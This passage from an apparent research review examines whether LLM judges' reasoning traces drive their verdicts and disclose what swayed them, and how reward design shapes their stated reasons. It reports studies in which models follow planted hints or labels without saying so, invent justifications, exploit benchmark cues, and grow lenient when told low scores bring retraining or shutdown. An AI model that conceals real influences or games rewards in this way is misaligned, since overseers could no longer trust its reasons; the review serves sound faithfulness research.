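Xu also found that in 279 responses where gpt-oss-120b wrote some reasoning before its verdict, the model gave the chosen verdict a probability of at least 0.99998 at the point where it appeared. Xu concludes that the decision had already been made in the prose and that the verdict only repeated it. The probability would look the same whether the prose had led to the decision or only reported it. For the cut-short test, the cut therefore has to come before any sentence that announces the winner, because otherwise the test will only show that the judge can copy a decision already stated in the text.

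### An early verdict that still depends on its justification

The clearest demonstration that a verdict can be reached early and still depend on the reasons comes from LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. J1 and RM-R1 write from left to right, whereas LLaDA-8B starts with an output made up entirely of blanks and fills them in one at a time, in any order. Every word it has filled in can influence all the others. It can therefore settle the verdict before it writes the justification, even if the justification comes first on the page.

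In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had LLaDA check 500 factual claims against evidence. The model usually filled in the verdict within the first few steps, whichever order the prompt asked for. Delaying the verdict lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 79.2% when half of the output had to come first, and to 71.9% when 90% had to. The model's early prediction was often correct but changed to a wrong one as the justification grew.

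Devasier then forced the wrong verdict and let the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, mostly through faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. For example, one true claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. With the verdict forced to "false", the model wrote that the confirmation took place on September 26, a date that appears nowhere in the evidence.

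In the reverse test, the model received these corrupted justifications, with telltale words such as "true" and "false" hidden, and filled in only the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it received justifications written by people. Given the invented September date, for example, it judged the claim about Barrett false. LLaDA could therefore reach a verdict almost at once, but a bad justification could still change that verdict from right to wrong.

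This is a single model with justifications of about 48 tokens, a tenth of the length of a typical J1 trace. Its verdict could also change while the justification was forming, whereas a judge that writes from left to right gives its verdict once, at the end. The same logic still applies to such a judge. If it commits to a verdict early when nobody interferes with the trace, that does not show whether the verdict depends on the trace, that is, whether a different trace would change it.

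### Why early commitment doesn't make a trace idle

Many claims about early commitment are based on probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that activations can encode the answer before the reasoning begins. But a probe may pick up a tendency that the model doesn't yet act on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared probes with the answer that models preferred at each point in written-out calculations. The preferred answer changed substantially and usually became stably correct only near the end.

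*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses a stricter definition. A model has committed at the first point, before its answer is visible, where it prefers its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and doesn't change its preference later. The verdict can still depend on the reasoning after that point. For example, a judge may prefer A by a sufficient margin from the start, then check A's arithmetic and find it correct. Its preference never changes, so it counts as committed from the start, but it would have switched to B if it had found an error.

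Causal importance may also be low because the decisive reason comes early. Suppose an undecided judge finds a fatal error in B within the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest on smaller points. The trace's causal importance would be about 3% of the maximum, because the score averages over the whole trace. Most of the trace would have no effect on the verdict, but the verdict would still depend entirely on the sentence that identified the error.

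### What a test on trained judges could look like

Even without an intervention, GRPO training gives some evidence that a judge's verdict depends on its trace. GRPO learns only from pairs on which the sampled judgments earn different rewards, which for most of these judges means that some samples end in A and others in B. All the samples come from the same model and prompt, so the difference must come from the sampled text. If the verdict itself is as certain as in Xu's responses, the samples must diverge earlier, in the trace, and on those pairs the verdict depends on what the judge happened to write. But it may depend on very little of the reasoning. An early phrase such as "Answer A is stronger", sampled by chance, could sway the verdict, with the reasons following from it.

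The same split pairs would make a good test. A researcher could take one trace that ended in A and one that ended in B, remove every sentence that announces a winner, cut both traces off at several points, and have the judge give a verdict from each partial trace. If the verdicts first diverge when a specific flaw appears in the trace, the reasons are determining the verdict. If they diverge at the first vague expression of preference, the later reasons are probably justifications. This test adds nothing false to the traces, so it avoids part of the objection to corrupted traces.

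Split pairs are by definition close calls for the judge, so pairs with unanimous verdicts need another method. One could have the judge write a trace with the answers swapped, then attach that trace to the answers in their original order, so that every remark about A describes B. A verdict that follows the trace would show that the trace can override the answers, while one that stays with the better answer would show that the judge still uses the answers directly.

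Studies should report results by type of task. Chen and colleagues report that the 32B RM-R1 built on DeepSeek's model gets 91.8% of the math pairs in RM-Bench right, but only 74.2% of the chat pairs. If judges resemble the solvers, the verdict should depend most on the trace when the judge has to calculate, and least when a first impression is usually good enough.

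## Does the trace reveal what swayed the verdict?

An LLM judge may favour an answer partly because it comes first or because a label attributes it to an expert. In most published tests that changed only such a feature, verdicts shifted and the written reasons seldom mentioned it. For judges trained by reinforcement learning, there seems to be no count of how often the written reasons mention a feature that shifted the verdict. The closest evidence is how often these judges change their verdicts when the two answers swap places.

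### Answer order

J1 prompts the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The table, with results from Whitehouse and colleagues, shows how often pairwise judges preferred a different answer after swapping their order, and how often pointwise judges gave both answers the same score.

| Judge | Flips or ties, PPE (checkable) | Flips or ties, JudgeBench | Right in both orders, PPE |
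|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B, pairwise | 44.1% | 37.4% | 30.2% |
| J1 8B, trained on one random order | 36.7% | 32.9% | 38.3% |
| J1 8B, trained on both orders | 36.8% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| J1 8B, with consistency reward | 28.7% | 26.0% | 43.9% |
| J1 70B, pairwise | 21.9% | 20.6% | 61.2% |
| Untrained 8B, pointwise | 25.1% | 26.9% | 42.9% |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 9.4% | 8.0% | 53.8% |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 13.7% | 16.6% | 65.0% |

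Training made the verdict less likely to flip when the two answers were swapped, but many flips remained. In each flip, the judge wrote two traces that reached opposite conclusions about the same answers, so remarks about the answers' quality can't fully explain the difference. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report whether any trace mentions order. The prompt forbids the judge to let order affect the verdict, so a trace that admitted its influence would show the judge breaking that rule, which could lead the judge to leave it out.

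Some flips may be noise, though. The judges always output the most probable next word, so repeating a prompt would give the same verdict, but any small change to the prompt might change the verdict on a close pair. A judge that guessed at random would flip on half the pairs, so J1 8B's flip rate of 36.8% would fit a judge that guessed on about 74% of them. If it got all the others right, its accuracy would be 63%, not far from the actual 59%.

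On JudgeBench, noise can explain at most some of the flips. Random flips would favour neither order, but J1 8B was right on 63.1% of pairs in one order and 51.4% in the other, so its roughly 97 flips split about 69 to 28, far too unevenly for chance. With the consistency reward, the imbalance was about as large but reversed (52.3% and 64.6%), so this judge apparently favoured the other position. A control that made a trivial change to the prompt but kept the order would show how many of the remaining flips are noise.

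Scoring each answer separately removes the order effect but produces ties. It also raises the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, though the pointwise judge is not necessarily better at recognising the right answer. If its ties were broken at random, the 8B version would be right on about 58.5% of the PPE pairs, close to the pairwise version's average of 58.8% over the two orders. Averaging the scores from 32 separate traces breaks many ties and raises the pointwise 8B judge's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.7%. Neither separate scoring nor averaging protects the judge against being swayed by features of an answer such as length or a confident tone.

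### Labels, badges and padding

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, designed a causal test for such features. A judge compares two summaries of the same document, and the researchers change only the labels attached to them. They used five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** labels that correctly name the source, a language model or older extraction software.
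- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** an official-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-After:** swapped labels, followed by the true ones once the judge has decided.

In most tests, one model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little real difference between them. The five judges were prompted models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the basic version, they gave a verdict and then explained it in two to four sentences, so the explanation could not have led to the verdict.

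After the true labels appeared, these judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When they first had to collect quotations from the texts and score the summaries on that evidence alone, they changed only 5% to 22%. This is partly because, without labels, the quotation method produced ties for 82% to 94% of the pairs, which is sensible for near-identical summaries. Models also tend to reconsider when asked again, and repeating the question without new labels would show how much that contributes.

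The measure of label influence, the share of all movement in the verdicts that goes towards the label, is harder to interpret. The basic judges scored 1.00, the maximum, with true labels and about 0 with swapped ones. Tapwal and colleagues take the second figure to mean that misleading labels had little influence. But a judge that moved towards the same summary whenever it saw labels, true or swapped, would also score 1 with true labels and 0 with swapped ones.

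Padding one summary with redundant text moved 4% to 11% of the basic judges' verdicts towards it, and a more assertive tone had an effect of the same size. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased both effects (to 8% to 14%), while the quotation method kept the shift to 2% or less. Between 30% and 55% of the basic judges' explanations used language that fitted the padding. When an explanation praises a padded summary as detailed, the reader learns that the judge liked the detail but not that the detail was repetition.

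The explanations also changed when the verdict didn't, but the reported size of that change is doubtful. On the paper's scale, identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts would score about 0.5. With changed labels, the average score was 0.75 to 0.81, which would make two explanations of the same verdict more different than unrelated texts. The paper gives no confidence intervals for any of these results.

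### How often judges mention a planted label

Tapwal and colleagues measured the tone of explanations, while two other studies counted how often explanations mentioned the label. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) attached invented dates and sources to 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured answers attributed to a human over those attributed to a language model. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its explanations.

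*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the age, gender, ethnicity and education of each answer's author. The table shows the results for dates. The shift is the change in how often the judge picked the first answer when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | ELI5: shift | ELI5: mentions date | LitBench: shift | LitBench: mentions date |
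|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choice of stories shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen3 often mentioned the date when judging a factual answer, where its age might reasonably matter, but almost never when judging stories.

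Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, yet swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Counting mentions can therefore overstate or understate a label's influence, and only swapping the label shows whether it mattered.

These explanations, like those in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, were short and came after the verdict. A judge such as J1 writes hundreds of words before its verdict and has more room to mention a label, so its traces may mention labels even though these explanations never did.

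### A test with reasoning before the verdict

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The judge was DeepSeek's 32B distilled version of Qwen, the model from which the RM-R1 judge with the short prompt was trained. It had to label 1,520 fixed responses safe or unsafe. In three of the four conditions, the prompt contained an extra sentence saying that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

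The judge's verdicts shifted most on borderline responses to harmful requests. It called 33.1% of them unsafe without the extra sentence and 23.3% when the sentence said that high scores meant release. The shift was 7.1 points when it mentioned retraining and 2.3 when it mentioned shutdown. Gupta and colleagues searched all 4,560 traces from these three conditions for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment or stakes in general, and found none.

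The omission from the traces is better established than the size of the effect. The 9.8-point shift is about 15 responses out of 150 and is the largest of many comparisons. This judge also sampled its words at random, so some verdicts would have changed on a second run. Gupta and colleagues point out that 58 of 72 comparisons showed leniency or no change, but this count includes cases where the judge already called nothing unsafe and couldn't become more lenient. The three conditions also share one baseline, so an unusually strict baseline run would make all three look lenient.

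Two larger judges that didn't sample at random give firmer support. Both became 4 to 7 points more lenient on the borderline responses in all three conditions. Oddly, though, the prospect of release to millions made judges more lenient instead of stricter. Any added sentence might have had this effect, so a neutral one would have been a useful control.

Reasoning at length may at least reduce the biases that a trace would need to disclose. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with their thinking mode on and off. With it on, they were less affected by answer order, claims about majority opinion, the names of well-known systems and irrelevant details.

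### Hints in reasoning models

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions that contained hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When the models had used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The traces that left it out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

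The same project tested outcome-only training, the kind that most judges receive. The researchers rewarded an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for right answers to hard mathematics and coding problems. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the wrong answer.

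Judges can also learn to exploit unintended cues in their training data, such as the formatting marker that RM-R1's developers removed. A judge can look almost perfect on a benchmark because of such a cue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) fine-tuned two small models to find the faulty step in logs of an AI agent's work. The agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors. The fine-tuned judges found 99.7% to 100% of the errors, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points. The fine-tuned judges learned by imitating labels, not by reinforcement learning, and the experiment examined only their answers.

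Anthropic acknowledges that the hints were contrived and that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. A model that can't solve a problem without its trace might be less able to leave out what it relied on.

### Newer figures, and why they disagree

More recent models seem to mention hints much more often, though the size of the change depends on the method of counting. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 traces in which twelve open-weight models had switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested, and classified them by three methods. The first searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models for traces in which the search found nothing. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

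| Model | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| All twelve models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The choice of method even changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the twelve with the panel and seventh with Claude. (The overall figure for the phrase search is uncertain, because the paper's results by type of hint imply about 82% instead of 74.4%. The other two overall figures add up.)

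Most of the disagreement is about what counts as disclosure. Suppose a trace includes the professor's suggestion of B, followed by chemical reasoning that also leads to B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude doesn't, because the trace presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, the panel method found acknowledgement in 97.3% of traces and Claude in 53.9%. Only the panel method found it in 883 of those traces, and only Claude found it in 2.

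DeepSeek-R1's rate of 75% to 95% is far above Anthropic's 39%, but the two studies used different prompts, model versions and classifiers, so the gap isn't evidence that models have become more open. Young also had no human labels to check the classifiers against. For a judge, the stricter standard, which requires the trace to disclose that a cue mattered, is usually more useful. A trace that notes an answer's expert label and then credits the answer's clarity mentions the label but doesn't disclose that it affected the verdict.

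### Does silence make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omitted hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. A trace compresses a great deal of computation into a few sentences, so it can't list every influence. A hint may also affect the answer by changing which arguments the model writes down. In that case the trace is incomplete, but the reasoning in it still led to the answer.

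To test this, they separated two routes from hint to answer. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the trace written without the hint and $c_h$ the trace written with it. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are the averages of

$$p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

A hypothetical judge gives answer B a 30% chance. If we add an expert label to B but keep the judge's original trace, the chance rises to 35%, a direct effect of 5 points. If we instead remove the label but keep the trace the judge wrote when the label was there, the chance rises from 30% to 55%, an indirect effect of 25 points. Here the label works mainly through the written reasons, even if none of them mentions an expert.

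Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind for all three small models they tested with the professor hint, in traces that didn't acknowledge the hint. When the hint was instead hidden in metadata that gave away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect one, so the trace looked more like a justification written afterwards. Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length, had a negative indirect effect with the metadata hint, so its trace made the hinted answer less likely.

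Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this reached almost 90% for one model after 16 attempts, and they conclude that the model could have mentioned the hint all along. But the chance of at least one mention can only rise with more attempts. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would also give about 90%, yet someone who read a single trace would find no mention of it 87% of the time. In the small models, the chance barely rose for two less conspicuous hints. This result is more informative, and it suggests that traces hardly ever mention some influences.

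The classifier for detecting mentions was also poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on traces with none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

The indirect effects are good evidence that a trace can affect the verdict even when it leaves out something that influenced the judge. They are less useful to someone who reads traces to catch bias. If an expert label makes a judge overlook an error in B, and the judge then reasons its way to B, the trace contributes to the verdict but doesn't tell the reader about the label. Detecting the bias requires swapping the label, whichever side is right about what "faithful" means.

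The same analysis could be applied to the cases where J1's verdict flips when the answers are swapped. A researcher could take the trace written for one order, correct the answers' names, and give it to J1 with the answers in the other order. If the verdict changes, the order affected it through the written reasons. The trace would probably not mention order, but a careful reader might still see its effect, for example if a flaw appears in only one of the two traces.

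## What does rewarding only the verdict do to the reasons, and what do other rewards change?

When training rewards only a judge's verdicts, its stated reasons can get worse even as its verdicts get better. Two research groups have measured this decline by comparing the same models before and after training. Several methods published in 2026 also reward the reasons, and judges trained with them give better reasons and usually more accurate verdicts. It is less clear whether these judges rely on the better reasons to reach their verdicts or have only learned to write them.

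### Why the reward ignores the reasons

Sun and colleagues, who developed the scores for soundness, coverage and decision support, put the problem formally. Let $x$ be a prompt with two answers and $v^*$ the right verdict. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, a judge's average reward is

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(v^* \mid x)\,\right]$$

Two judges with the same accuracy therefore earn the same reward, whatever they write. The reasons $r$ appear only if we split the probability over everything the judge might write before its verdict:

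$$p(v^* \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(v^* \mid r, x)$$

Reasons affect the reward only through how often they lead to the right verdict. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time after pointing out a calculation error in B, and also 80% of the time after writing that A is clearer. It could replace every remark about a calculation error with one about clarity, and its reward would stay the same.

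This explains why bad reasons can persist through training, but not why they would become more common. The vaguer remarks would steadily increase only if they led to the right verdict slightly more often. That could happen if a judge that searches hard for errors sometimes reports one that isn't there and picks the wrong answer.

### How the reasons changed

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* makes the most detailed comparison. It uses GRPO to train two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, on pairs from HelpSteer3. One version of each judge received a reward for its verdict alone, and the other received a hybrid reward for both its reasons and its verdict. Their training was otherwise identical.

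The table shows rationale consistency, the share of the experts' reasons that the judge's list recovers.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Verdict-only reward | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Hybrid reward | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

The HelpSteer3 pairs have 4.37 human reasons on average, so the judge matched slightly more than one reason per pair before verdict-only training and slightly less than one after it. The drop was larger on creative writing, which came from a different source than the training data. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are for the 14B or the 30B judge.

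Verdict-only training also changed the type of reason. Before training, most reasons cited specific evidence, such as where an error occurs. Afterwards, more were generic, for example that the code has a logical error or that one answer is more detailed. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. Remarks about style alone and claims nobody could check also became more common.

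DeepSeek-R1 assigned these labels, and the paper doesn't report how often people would agree with them. Some of the one-sided praise may be harmless. If a judge lists "A includes a safety warning" and, separately, "B has no safety warning", the first reason is one-sided, but together they compare the two answers. The researchers suggest that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. The labels can't establish this because they describe what the judge wrote, not how it reached its verdict.

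The fall in rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 may also overstate the damage. The human lists for that dataset leave out strengths, so a judge that switches from criticizing the loser to praising the winner can match fewer items even if everything it writes is true. The creative-writing lists do include strengths, so this is a weaker explanation for the larger fall there.

### How far the result generalises

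Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with PPO instead of GRPO and on a broader mix of data. They measured how often correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the decisive factors in a reference explanation. To reduce such cases, their method, R-Align, rewards judges for reasons that match the reference as well as for correct verdicts.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
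| 8B, before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| 8B, verdict-only reward | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| 8B, R-Align | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| 14B, before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| 14B, verdict-only reward | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| 14B, R-Align | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

Verdict-only training made the 14B judge's reasons worse on all three datasets, by 7 to 9 points, but hardly changed the 8B judge's. The larger judge had started with better reasons and ended up near the smaller one's level. On RewardBench 2, the 8B judge gave a right verdict with matching reasons on 66.1% of pairs, up from 62.4%, because its accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.2%.

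Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in vocabulary. On HelpSteer3, a judge trained only on verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while one also trained on human critiques used 4,436. The verdict-only judge relied more on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the other relied more on words such as "incorrect" and "unusable". Wang and colleagues give no count for the untrained model, so the difference may come entirely from what the human critiques added.

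The rates depend heavily on the prompt. Sun and colleagues' prompt asks for an observation about each answer on every criterion, and only 3.6% of the reasons from their untrained judge were one-sided praise, compared with 17.76% in the Qwen team's experiment. The rise to 62% is therefore best treated as the result for one prompt and one group's judges. Both before-and-after comparisons also used Qwen3 models. J1 and RM-R1 learned from the same kind of reward, but no one seems to have compared their reasons before and after reinforcement learning.

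### Multiplying the two rewards

The hybrid reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies a score for the reasons by the reward for the verdict. The score is average precision, which gives more credit for matches near the top of the list:

$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P_k\, I_k$$

Here $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, $I_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge's list matches two. If the matches are in first and third place, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the matches are in fourth and fifth place, the score is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

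The product is zero if the verdict is wrong, but also if the verdict is right and none of the reasons match. For example, if three of five judgments have the right verdict and score 0.4, 0.1 and 0 for their reasons, the group's rewards are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, the first judgment gets an advantage of +1.94, the second gets 0, and each of the others gets −0.65. A reward for the verdict alone would have given all three right judgments +0.82. Under the hybrid reward, training discourages a right verdict with unmatched reasons as strongly as a wrong verdict. The judge can also learn from groups in which every verdict is right, whereas a verdict-only reward would give every judgment in such a group an advantage of zero.

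The hybrid reward raised the average over RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 76.8 to 82.9 for the 14B judge and from 80.3 to 84.6 for the 30B judge. The 14B judge gained most on JudgeBench, where its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1%, or about 32 more correct verdicts on 350 pairs. During training, the hybrid and verdict-only versions had earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, so the advantage appeared mainly on new kinds of pairs. The verdict-only judge may have learned shortcuts that work on HelpSteer3 but not elsewhere.

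The effect on the reasons is harder to interpret. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, but the reward almost guarantees this, since praise earns little credit when reasons are scored against a list of problems only. On creative writing, rationale consistency after training was only slightly higher than the untrained model's (0.2526 against 0.2385, on 207 pairs), so on unfamiliar material the hybrid reward mostly prevented a decline.

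The researchers also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, though the paper doesn't report how often. The reward didn't favour verdicts that followed from the reasons, so a judge could list three serious faults in A, choose A anyway and still earn full reward. Rewarding only the verdict similarly does nothing to favour sound reasons.

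### Stretching a small supply of human critiques

Human critiques are scarce. Wang and colleagues trained on 164,000 pairs but took human critiques only from HelpSteer3. Their method, RM-NLHF, gives a right verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus $\lambda$ of at most 1 if the critique is similar enough to the human one. A wrong verdict gets 0 and an invalid format gets −1. A right verdict with a poor critique therefore gets at least half of the maximum reward, whereas the hybrid reward could give it nothing.

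GPT-5-mini compares the critiques during training. In the check against 49 hand-labelled critiques, this comparison matched 42 of the labels, so GPT-5-mini may misjudge about one in seven.

Adding the bonus only where a critique exists is the simplest way to use scarce critiques, but Wang and colleagues found that it did worse than a verdict-only reward for all the data. They used critiques for half of HelpSteer3 and a verdict-only reward for the other half, and they attribute the worse result to the conflict between the two signals.

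They then trained a second model to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique. On pairs without a human critique, a right verdict gets a reward of 1 plus any amount by which the prediction exceeds 1. With $\lambda = 1$, a prediction of 1.6 gives a reward of 1.6, and a prediction of 0.7 gives 1. At every training step, the predictor first learns from the judge's latest critiques on pairs that have human critiques, and then scores the rest. The predictor became less accurate as the judge's writing changed if it wasn't updated this way. With the updates, using half the human critiques worked about as well as using all of them.

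The gain in accuracy is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper lists the 7B judge's average over seven benchmarks as 64.8%, but the seven scores average 63.4%. The same judge averaged 61.6% without the bonus, so the improvement is about 1.9 points instead of 3.2. Giving the bonus for good critiques even when the verdict was wrong lowered the average to 62.8%.

### Reference reasons written by a model

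R-Align gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the judge's explanation includes the decisive factors from a reference explanation. GPT-OSS-120B compares the two explanations during training.

Most of the training pairs have no annotators' comments, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote their references to justify the label, as it did for two of the test sets. The prompt tells Gemini not to choose a winner itself and, if the answers don't differ in any important way, to explain how minor factors such as tone or brevity justify the label. On a mislabelled pair, Gemini therefore has to argue for the worse answer, and the judge is rewarded for making the same argument. The traces that o3 corrected for RM-R1 have a similar weakness.

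R-Align clearly improved the match with the references, as the earlier table shows. But the test references came from the same procedure as the training references, so some of the improvement may come only from the judge learning to argue like Gemini. The effect on accuracy was mixed. The 14B judge scored 3.9 points higher on RewardBench 2 than it did with a verdict-only reward, but the same on PPE.

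### Scoring the reasons without a reference

DeCert, the training method that Sun and colleagues built on their scores, doesn't use reference explanations. Its quality score is the cube root of the product of soundness, coverage and decision support, so high scores on two of them can't offset a very low score on the third.

For each training pair, the researchers sampled three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They ranked them by

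$$Q = \frac{O + 0.5\,Q_{\text{reasons}}}{1.5}$$

where $O$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Because the reasons count only half as much as the verdict, a right verdict always ranks at least as high as a wrong one.

Both judgments about the travel time of light chose the right answer, so a verdict-only reward would give them the same score. The judgment that noticed the conversion error has a quality score of 0.981 and the other has 0.488, which gives them totals of 0.99 and 0.83.

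The model first learned to imitate the best judgments and then, through direct preference optimisation, to prefer the better judgment in each of about 8,000 pairs. In about 3,000 of these pairs, both verdicts were right and only the quality of the reasons differed. Like EvalPlanner, the model learned from a fixed set of judgments rather than through reinforcement learning, so it had less opportunity to find what the scoring model fails to detect.

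DeCert was more accurate than verdict-only training on the same data source. RM-Bench accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3-8B. Position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 39.1% to 42.6% for Llama and from 48.3% to 52.0% for Qwen, but each of these gains is only 12 or 13 pairs. Some of the improvement may come from having more training data, since a verdict-only method can't use pairs in which both verdicts are right.

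The reasons also improved by an outside standard. Sun and colleagues scored them against the human lists from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which DeCert hadn't used in training. Average precision rose from 0.206 to 0.262 with training. It was 0.221 when they left out the pairs that differed only in their reasons, so those pairs account for most of the gain. Conclusions that didn't follow from the stated premises fell from 21.5% of reasons to 3.3%. However, unsupported claims that one answer was more correct still made up 25.1% of reasons.

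If one model checks another's reasons, it needs a verifier of its own, and so does that verifier. Liang, Wang and colleagues call this the Matryoshka doll problem in *DUAL RM*. To avoid it, they reward a judge's reasoning for its practical effect on the quality of answers rather than for being correct.

Wang and colleagues tested their judges' critiques in a similar way, though they didn't train on the result. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite answers guided only by a judge's critiques. On a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the rewritten solutions worked when the critiques came from the RM-NLHF judge, compared with 82.3% for the verdict-only judge. Critiques that improve answers must be at least partly true, but the judge may still have reached its verdict for other reasons.

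### Using the judges to train other models

A judge's reasons matter most to developers if they affect what models learn from its rewards. Three of the groups used their judges as generative reward models and compared the results with those of a verdict-only judge.

| Judge used for training | Measure | Verdict-only judge | Judge also rewarded for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward, 30B | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |
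| Hybrid reward, 30B | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| R-Align, 8B | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| R-Align, 14B | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| RM-NLHF, 7B | Wins in direct comparison | 39.4% | 52.3% |

All five comparisons favour the judge rewarded for its reasons, some more clearly than others. The error margins overlap for the hard prompts but not for creative writing. In the direct comparison, the RM-NLHF-trained model led by 57.7% to 34.4% when Gemini 3 Pro chose the winner, but by only 47.2% to 41.6% when Kimi K2.5 did.

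Lai and colleagues also trained models using untrained Qwen3 judges, and those models averaged 58.1 and 59.1. Verdict-only training had therefore made the judges more accurate without noticeably improving the models trained with them. R-Align's advantage came largely from WildBench and Arena-Hard, where LLM judges do the scoring and may share the training judge's preferences. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the model scored 32.0 before training with any judge, 30.3 after training with the verdict-only judge and 26.9 after training with the 8B R-Align judge.

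Across the judges tested, the share of HelpSteer3 pairs on which a judge gave both the right verdict and matching reasons correlated strongly with the trained model's average score ($r$ = 0.95), while accuracy alone correlated weakly ($r$ = 0.37). These correlations are suggestive at best, because there were only a handful of judges and several were closely related. Stronger judges may also give better reasons and train better models without one causing the other.

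### Plausible reasons or honest ones?

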